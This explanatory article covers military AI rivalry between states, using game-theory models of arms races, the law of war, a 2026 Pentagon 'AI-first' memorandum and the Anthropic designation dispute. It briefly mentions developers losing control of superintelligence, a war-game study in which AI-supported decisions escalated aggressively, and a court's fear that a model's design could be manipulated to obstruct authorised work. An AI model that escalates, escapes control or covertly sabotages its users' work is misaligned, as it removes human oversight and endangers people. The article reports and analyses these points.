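# Military AI competition between states without a binding treaty

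## What military AI is and what governs it now

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from managing spare parts to choosing and striking targets. In its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, lists autonomous weapons, decision-support software, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis among the uses. States are building all of these into their forces. The law of war applies to them as it does to any other tool, but no treaty made for AI limits what a state may build. Governments and scholars disagree about whether states could agree on such a limit and then keep to it, and much of their argument relies on comparisons with older weapons, especially poison gas and nuclear arms.

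### The kinds of military AI

Some military AI does work that any large organisation would recognise. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mentions supply chains, maintenance, conflict forecasting and wargaming. AI also supports intelligence work. The French armed forces are bringing models from the Paris company Mistral AI into maritime surveillance, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of six countries that a UN disarmament institute commissioned from student researchers. An analyst might use such a system, which does not carry out attacks, to work out which ships are where.

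A decision-support system is software that suggests targets or plans while a person makes the formal decision. It can describe a situation (for example, by flagging a vehicle in hours of video), forecast what an enemy will do, or recommend an action. Russian forces in Ukraine have one program, Glaz, that extracts coordinates from drone video and another, Groza, that calculates range and firing data. The aim, according to Grantland and colleagues, is to let commanders decide faster. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes such tools as fully integrated into present-day wars, in planning, targeting and judging the effects of attacks.

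An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed and radar reflection, and that it fires when the readings match a stored description of a type of target. The person who switched it on therefore does not know which particular object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. Militaries have used such weapons for years, including the close-in weapon system, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches and can intervene.

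An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, and even a landmine meets the definition. A drone that only navigates by itself does not, nor does one that locks on to a target its operator has already picked. Most autonomous weapons in service today fire at missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians. The ICRC worries about a trend towards more kinds of target and towards offensive systems such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit.

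Blanchard and Bruun separate decision-support systems from autonomous weapons by their place in the targeting cycle, in which a military sets goals, lists targets, carries out the attack and assesses the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack, while decision-support systems can shape every stage. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, it hits the bus, but the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on it. This human check gives less protection when people defer to a machine's output, as they tend to do (psychologists call this automation bias). An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds has turned a decision-support system into something close to an autonomous weapon, however the law classifies it.

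AI-assisted cyber operations use software to find and attack an opponent's networks and data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) describes a sharp rise in programs that can do this without a human steering them. Buchan's early example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and was discovered in 2010. Stuxnet followed rules that its makers wrote by hand. Buchan also cites the more recent EyeSpy, AI-guided malware that the security company HYAS built in 2023 as a demonstration.

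Outsiders often cannot tell which of these uses they are looking at, even when the uses differ as much as summarising documents and selecting targets. Grantland and colleagues write that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. But they found no confirmed account of what the model did there, and Anthropic would not discuss it.

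### What a capability gap consists of

A capability gap is a difference between two sides' military AI large enough to change how a war between them would go. Model quality is only a partial measure of this gap, because models are one component of military AI and probably the easiest to obtain. Companies sell access to them, and some developers give them away. In early 2025, for example, the Chinese state arms maker Norinco presented a combat vehicle that runs on a model from DeepSeek, a commercial Chinese developer.

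Computing power is harder to get. American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese defence firms, which have had to work with older ones. China is working to bring 70 percent of the semiconductor supply chain inside the country by 2028, and Grantland and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is clearly temporary. A target doesn't justify that much confidence, though few would expect the restriction to last forever. France faces no such controls, but its defence AI agency still has a supercomputer among its projects.

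A country at war has an advantage in data that money cannot easily buy. By 2025 Russia had begun to collect battlefield data on a large scale, including video, telemetry, strike outcomes and the performance of individual drone operators. China has impressive drone swarms but has never used them in combat. A Brookings Institution analysis, quoted by Grantland and colleagues, found that nobody could assess the maturity of China's military AI "with high confidence".

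The remaining components are trained commanders and links between the software and military equipment. Commanders have to know when to distrust a recommendation. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, want officers' training to cover the system's limits and the cases where its advice conflicts with the purpose of the operation or the rules for using force. The software also has to connect to sensors, radios and guns. France is paying Airbus €50 million to build AI into its forces' weapons, information and communication systems, in addition to whatever the models cost.

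Suppose an army acquires a model that recognises tanks very well in test images. To destroy a tank with it, the army also needs a drone in the right place, a radio link that survives jamming, footage that resembles what the model learned from, an officer who reads the output correctly, and a gun within range. The enemy is working against all of these. It can paint its vehicles, build decoys, corrupt the data or attack the model directly, and Annett and Giordano count vulnerability to such attacks among the new weaknesses that AI brings into a military. A stronger model may help with some of the army's other needs, for instance by writing the code that connects the parts, but it cannot supply real footage that has not been recorded. Access to a strong model therefore does not by itself give military strength, and a capability gap is hard to measure before a war, even for the two governments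 concerned.

### Promises between states

If a builder breaks a contract, the customer can go to court, and the state will enforce the judgment. States have no such authority above them. International courts generally have jurisdiction over a state only if it has consented, and there is no police force to enforce their rulings against a major power. A government that promises to forgo a weapon therefore has to consider what would protect it if the other side cheats.

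This is the root of the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. It can happen even if neither side wants a war. One state builds faster targeting software because it fears falling behind. Its neighbour sees only that an attack would now come faster and builds its own, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Annett and Giordano describe one half of such a loop when they write that rival states' plans for "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used in every part of military operations, put pressure on American forces to speed up their own adoption. A Chinese analyst could easily write the same about American plans. The strength of this pressure depends on what each side stands to gain by arming, which game theorists study with payoff models.

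States try to escape the dilemma by making agreements, which differ in legal force. A binding agreement is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties. A declaration of principles creates none, so a state that ignores it may suffer embarrassment but has broken no law. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, finds that legal status seems to have made little difference to whether past limits on weapons held. Governments have broken treaties, especially in wartime, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement that restricts the export of certain missiles, has had some success. In the First World War, Germany even withdrew its saw-backed bayonet without any agreement.

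On this account, reciprocity keeps states to their limits, because each side expects the other to answer a violation with one of its own. Lamberth and Scharre rely on political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the law of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow also found that treaties helped governments settle what the limits were, and that in democracies domestic institutions made a signed treaty somewhat harder to abandon even after the enemy had broken it. Binding treaties therefore contribute to restraint, but less than reciprocity does.

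Reciprocity depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the risk that an inspector who sees enough to be sure of compliance will also see enough to plan an attack. The problem looks worse for software than for ships or missile silos, because the outside of a drone reveals little about whether a person or a program picks its targets.

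### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of war, covers every weapon and method of fighting, including those that use AI. Three of its rules matter most for military AI.

- **Distinction** requires fighting parties to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at the military side of each pair.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm that its planners expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
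- **Precautions in attack** oblige them to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, or calling the attack off when circumstances change.

In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself. It accepted that decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm if militaries design and use them well. A commander may consult the software but still has to judge whether an attack is lawful, and remains accountable for that judgement.

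The ICRC reasons that because nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, the commander must assess beforehand every strike it could make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That may be manageable for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea. A warship is a military target by its nature and will still be one in an hour, but a school is one only while, for example, soldiers are firing from it, and a soldier who surrenders is protected immediately. No stored target profile can keep up with such changes, so the ICRC considers autonomous attacks on people difficult if not impossible to reconcile with the principle of distinction. It also holds that a weapon is already unlawful if its users cannot understand or predict its behaviour. The ICRC's reading carries weight but does not bind states, which disagree about points as basic as when an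 "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when the state studies or develops the weapon and continues through its purchase and adoption. It binds more than 170 states, but Buchan notes that, as of 2019, observers knew of fewer than 20 countries that conducted such reviews. The United States and Israel conduct them without having joined the protocol, though the United States treats its reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 binds states outside the protocol. Buchan argues that every state still has a narrower duty to review a weapon before fielding it, because the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the law of war.

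AI makes weapons reviews harder to do well. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, and if a weapon keeps learning after activation, its test results apply to an earlier version. A review may stop an unlawful weapon, but it would do little to reassure a rival even if these technical problems were solved. Each state reviews its own weapons by its own internal procedure, and Article 36 does not oblige it to show anyone the result.

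### What is missing

No binding agreement specifically addresses military AI. Older treaties cover a few weapons that happen to be autonomous, but because of their effects on people; the ban on anti-personnel mines is the clearest example. The texts that do address military AI are non-binding declarations. The United States issued one on responsible military use in 2023, and 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit signed another. Grantland and colleagues record that neither the United States nor China signed the 2026 declaration. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports much broader support for a UN General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are not binding either.

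The closest thing to a treaty negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties gave their expert group two years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Even a binding instrument would cover only autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems, cyber operations and intelligence analysis would remain under the general law of war and each government's own policy.

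Three claims recur in the argument over whether states should, or could, go further:

1. No state can afford to forgo military AI while its rivals pursue it.
2. A wide capability gap between states can make war worse for civilians.
3. The history of nuclear and chemical weapons shows whether restraint can hold.

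## The argument that no state can afford to forgo military AI

The claim that no state can afford to forgo military AI while its rivals pursue it is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. AI gives a real advantage in war.
2. Rivals will pursue that advantage.
3. If they promised restraint, nobody could confirm that they were keeping the promise.
4. Falling behind is worse than racing.

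Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has stated the last premise directly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote this claim in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and reject it. Ferguson (2026) defends something close to the whole argument in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*. Ferguson invests in technology and discloses stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and six AI venture funds, though this doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

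### The evidence each premise needs

Showing that AI gives an advantage requires cases in which a force did better with AI than it would have done without it. Ferguson gives four reasons to expect such cases. No human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. AI already beats people at navigating terrain, finding targets and evading defences. Missiles and drones arrive faster than people can react. And chips are now cheap enough for every drone to carry its own software, which makes drones less dependent on radio links that the enemy can jam. The point about reaction time is the best established, since ships already rely on automatic guns to stop missiles. Ferguson's battlefield figures from Ukraine are harder to use as evidence for AI, because they count drone strikes, and many drones have human pilots.

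The argument depends on the premise that rivals would keep pursuing military AI even if the other side stopped, which is harder to show than that they are pursuing it now. Ferguson doubts that the United States or China would accept limits on the most advanced AI while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies are also pursuing it. Arbel and Tokson suspect that belief in a race helps to create one by setting off the security dilemma. If so, the premise is true partly because governments act on it, and if one state visibly slowed down, its rival might too, though there is little evidence either way.

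Ferguson's argument about verification is stronger. A government can hide or falsify software and training data. Vaynman and Volpe, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses overlap so much that inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. They make an exception for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) because a project to build it would need the largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train such a system across scattered sites.

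The comparison between falling behind and racing is the hardest to settle, because someone has to put a price on both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a formal version. A state's security U depends on its own capability m and its rival's:

U_A = m_A − ψ m_B

The positive number ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. If A slows down to make its systems safer while B keeps going, A's security falls, so both cut their safety work to the minimum. The formula makes racing the better choice because it has no term for accidents, the main danger of racing. It leaves them out on the ground that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future.

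Fearon, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts the other half of the comparison. Even a state with a massive lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, because the defender can use decoys, vary its routines and keep its weapons off networks. Falling behind would therefore be bad for China or the United States, but probably not fatal. A state without nuclear weapons lacks this protection, so the premise is more convincing for Ukraine than for China or the United States.

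### Two states with two choices

A small example shows how the premises combine. States A and B each choose to arm with military AI or show restraint. Higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A arms** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

State A is better off arming whether or not state B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming rather than 3, and if B arms, A gets 2 by arming rather than 1. B is in the same position, so both arm and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither armed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) applies the term to American and Chinese military AI, and a Dutch minister has applied it to states in general.

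Trust doesn't lead to restraint in this game, because A gains by arming even if it is certain that B will hold back. Making the race more harmful to both states does little to change this. If mutual arming is worth 1.5 to A instead of 2, A still prefers it to the 1 it would get by abstaining alone.

A lot depends on the 4, however. Suppose that arming alone pays only 2.5, perhaps because the lone armer provokes an attack, has accidents with untested weapons, or loses its lead to copying within months. A's best choice now depends on what it expects of B. If B restrains itself with probability p, A's average payoffs are:

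- restraint: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- arming: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Restraint is at least as good as arming when p is two-thirds or more. The game then becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on how much they trust each other.

Katzke and Futerman think that in a race to superintelligence, each state would do better to hold back if its rival did too. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The developers might lose control of the system. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own government. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races,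 it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state does better to hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will too, so they think verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

Anyone can get a stag hunt by picking the right payoffs, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to base the payoffs on features of the world. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The game depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how confident people are that superintelligence is possible. Both states pause out of self-interest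 if a loss of control would be bad enough, and both race if it would be mild enough. In between, the game may be a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model with a much grimmer result: the expected loss from a disaster does not affect when a state goes ahead. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds its fire stays alive, so a more destructive war makes both sides more careful. In this model of an AI race, waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival may cause the same disaster. A state faces the same expected loss whether or not it races, so the loss cancels out of its decision. The two models therefore differ on whether one state's restraint makes a disaster less likely, which depends on whether the other state then pauses too or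 somebody else builds the system anyway.

These papers are about superintelligence, and their reasons for expecting a stag hunt apply only weakly to ordinary military AI. Software that finds enemy artillery is unlikely to provoke a pre-emptive war or overthrow the state that owns it. For uses like that, the first table seems more accurate, and an agreement would have to rely on detecting violations.

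### What inspection and a treaty add

Go back to the first table, where arming alone pays 4, and suppose that the two states have agreed on restraint and let inspectors in. Undetected cheating still pays 4. If the inspectors detect it, the other side arms as well, and the cheat gets 2. When the chance of detection is d, cheating pays on average

2d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − 2d

Honest restraint yields 3, so cheating offers no advantage once d reaches one half, a much easier standard to meet than certainty. A cautious government would want a margin above one half, because it can only guess at its rival's payoffs and gets 1 if it guesses wrong.

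The threshold also depends on how quickly the victim can respond. If a state caught cheating keeps some of its head start and ends up with x instead of 2, the chance of detection has to be at least 1/(4 − x), which is two-thirds when x is 2.5 and certainty when x is 3. If x is above 3, a state does better by cheating even if inspectors catch it every time. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) ranks possible AI agreements by how little they would improve the first defector's chance of winning a resumed race, and treats agreements that rely on verification alone as dangerous in some circumstances.

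A binding agreement can improve these numbers. It defines cheating, which matters when the same program could either advise a gunner or fire the gun. It can give inspectors a legal right of entry. It can also make getting caught worse, through sanctions, lost allies or trouble with courts and legislators at home. If those penalties lower the payoff for detected cheating from 2 to 1.5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from one half to two-fifths.

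But if nobody can detect cheating, d is zero, and a state that cheats secretly gets 4 even under the strictest treaty. Legal duty alone then restrains only governments that feel bound by it. A victim of cheating also needs engineers, chips and data to arm in response, and a treaty cannot supply them. A government that worries about cheating will therefore want to continue its research under the agreement, and its rival may well see that research as preparation to cheat.

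### Competitors who skimp on safety

The table has only two choices, arming or not. Real competitors also decide how careful to be, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model that decision in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they note that it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as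 bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. Against that, it runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, and so

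s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both settle on s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Knowing more about the rival raises the chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between them. The leader lowers its safety level, s, until the follower no longer wants to overtake. To win, the follower would have to drop its own safety level to s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. These are equal when s = Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.3 therefore runs at a safety level of 0.3, and one whose rival has caught up takes no precautions. If capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, the average gap is one-third, so the chance of disaster rises from a half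 to two-thirds.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Halving the enmity helps a great deal, and in one case it removes the danger entirely.

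The teams in the model cannot agree to stop, and they learn how strong a rival is, not whether it is keeping a promise, so the result is not a case against inspection. Later models give a more mixed picture. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that race to field a dangerous military technology. It finds that information about rivals has two opposing effects, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them but not when they discover a narrow one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold each other to a safe pace.

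Policy specialists disagree in a similar way. Kreps, in the collection that also includes Brundage, argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Brundage replies that fast competition is what makes companies and states cut corners. The disagreement can't be settled by algebra, because the answer depends on whether governments would use knowledge of their rivals' capabilities to race or to reach an agreement.

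There is some evidence that people skimp on safety as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race turned to unsafe development in response to competition and their rivals' moves, and a general taste for risk did not explain it. They were more careful when the risk to themselves was high, though some still took it. Defence ministries may behave differently from participants in an experiment, but *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives a military example, the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so militaries evidently skimp even without a rival, and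 Scharre fears that a rival would make them do it more.

### Objections to the race argument

Scharre mainly objects to the term "arms race". AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of its long-run benefit to national power may come from the civilian economy. The spending didn't fit the term either. By one standard definition, military budgets in an arms race grow by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. In fiscal year 2020, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget.

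That figure is now out of date, and spending was always a poor measure of software, which can matter far more than it costs. More importantly, a defender of the race argument can accept all of this. None of the four premises is about budgets, and Scharre accepts that states face a security dilemma over AI and that the United States should keep adopting it. The comparison with electricity may even support the race argument, because no state will give up the civilian AI from which its armed forces can borrow.

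Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, objects to how politicians and companies use the race story. The American senator Ted Cruz has used it against "European-style regulations", and AI companies against state laws. China has a milder version. Its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft but kept strict controls on content. Abiri points out that weakening safety rules for speed makes strategic sense only if the rules slow developers down appreciably, the extra speed produces a lasting lead, and getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

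The evidence against a lasting lead in AI models is fairly good. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times the computing infrastructure. Arbel and Tokson also cite o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version within four months. The evidence that rules slow development only a little is thinner, since much of the research that Abiri cites concerns environmental regulation.

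One reply is that a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if a war started during that time. Chatbot ratings are also a poor measure of the capability gap between armed forces, since models are only one part of it. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because they rest on industrial capacity and know-how that nobody can download. Talk of a race has not ruled out every form of oversight, either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies agreed in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, though the accord is voluntary.

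Abiri's objection therefore weakens the step from "we must compete" to "we must deregulate" more than it weakens the case for military AI. It does weaken the fourth premise a little, because if rivals can copy a lead within months, a state that falls behind in models can catch up just as quickly, provided it has kept enough expertise to do the copying.

The most damaging objection seems to be that "adopt AI" does not imply "adopt every use of AI". Katzke and Futerman similarly observe that the United States can seek a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. The premises have to hold separately for each use, and often they don't. AI that forecasts demand for spare parts gives an advantage, but it poses little threat to anyone, and no one is proposing to ban it. An autonomous weapon that often attacks its owner's troops would give no advantage. In the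 example, arming alone with it might yield less than 3, and arming against an armed rival might yield less than abstaining. If so, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does, and a state can drop the weapon without a treaty, as Germany dropped its saw-backed bayonet.

The race argument is strongest for uses that fall between these cases, where the advantage is large and outsiders can't see whether a state has adopted them. Using AI to make decisions faster is the obvious example. A state might decide to keep a person in charge of each attack, but its rival would know that a software update could remove that person. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its competitors' machines made decisions faster than its own people did, "even if they're bad". Scharre compares the danger to high-speed trading, which has caused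 sudden crashes in financial markets. Market regulators can require automatic halts when prices move too quickly. States at war have no regulator, so they would have to agree on halts themselves.

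## The American strategy of January 2026 and the rivalry with China

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first" in a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The orders followed much of the race argument. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins".

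### What the memorandum orders

The strategy's most concrete order requires the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a main criterion when choosing a supplier. Thirty days is probably enough to put a new model into an office assistant, but it looks short for targeting work, where officers who have learned when to distrust one model must learn this again for its successor. Rivals can study a model from the day it is publicly released, so any lead has to come from adopting it faster.

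Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that slow adoption, along with contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the Pentagon's own rules. One of these is Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The memorandum does not mention that directive, and no waiver could release American forces from the law of war. Still, Chinese officials could not put much trust in the Pentagon's rules as evidence of American restraint on autonomous weapons, because the board can waive them.

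The memorandum also starts seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader who reports progress monthly, and each had six months to give a first demonstration.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
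| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better and faster simulations, to stay ahead of opponents that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence moves from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Three million staff get access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | AI agents take on office work |

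The two administrative projects mostly involve AI that nobody proposes to ban. Project Grant is hard to judge because its description is so vague that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, only paraphrases it. Agent Network deserves the most attention. Hegseth describes it as battle management and decision support, but its scope includes "kill chain execution", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. If AI agents carry out most of those steps, the person who formally decides may have little time or information with which to disagree. The memorandum does not specify whether a person must approve each strike.

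### How much of the race argument it supports

The first premise of the race argument is that AI gives a real advantage in war. Hegseth predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" but cites no battle, exercise or test. He comes closest to evidence with a list of American strengths, such as computing power, private capital and data from two decades of military operations. These would help the United States if AI proved decisive, but they don't show that it will be. The data may also help less than Hegseth expects, since American forces spent most of those two decades fighting insurgents, who had no navy or air force.

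The orders should eventually produce some evidence of how useful the AI systems are, because the projects have to measure how much people use each system and how it affects a mission. Usage is a poor measure, though, because Hegseth has ordered everyone in his department to use AI. He also wants officials to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, although comparison with those exercises could show whether a force does better with it.

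The second premise is that rivals will pursue the advantage. The unclassified text refers to "adversaries" but never names China or Russia, and it gives no figure for what any rival has built. A classified annex covers further projects and may contain evidence about rivals. The unclassified text does not discuss the third premise, that nobody could verify a promise of restraint. Hegseth does not consider an agreement with a rival, and the only diplomacy in the memorandum is cooperation with allies and partners.

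Hegseth states the fourth premise most bluntly, when he ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. He begins the sentence with "We must accept that" and gives no argument for it. The ranking is defensible as advice to a bureaucracy that can take years to approve software, and it is probably right for most of what GenAI.mil does. But Hegseth applies it to every use, so it covers an agent that plans strikes as well as one that drafts travel claims. An essay from the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute cites a study of military war games in which decision-making with AI support tended towards aggressive escalation. If systems like Agent Network share that tendency, haste could cause the kind of war that the strategy is supposed to deter or win.

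Hegseth also claims that the United States is already ahead and has operational data that "no other military can replicate". In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead without being overtaken, so a government that believed it was ahead would have less reason than its rivals to take risks.

### "Any lawful use" and the suppliers

Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until early July, to start writing "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The models it buys must also be free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military applications. AI companies normally attach such restrictions to their products, and Holland & Knight foresaw tension between the clause and the companies' policies. A supplier that accepts the clause gives up its say over uses that the Pentagon considers lawful, which matters more because each state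 judges the legality of its own autonomous weapons.

Companies had objected to military work before. Google let its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, lapse after staff protested in 2018. In 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's two limits would still have allowed most military uses of AI, including logistics and foreign intelligence analysis, but the negotiations failed.

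Instead of simply letting the contract end, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security in two steps, on 27 February and 3 March, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

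Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. The California court blocked the measures in March. Within days of the order taking effect, the civilian government's purchasing agency announced that it was restoring access to Anthropic's technology (timeline by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). In August the court ruled for the company and called the government's record "slim". It found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

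The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other statute, sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It reasoned that the harm to Anthropic was financial and fairly contained, while a suspension would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

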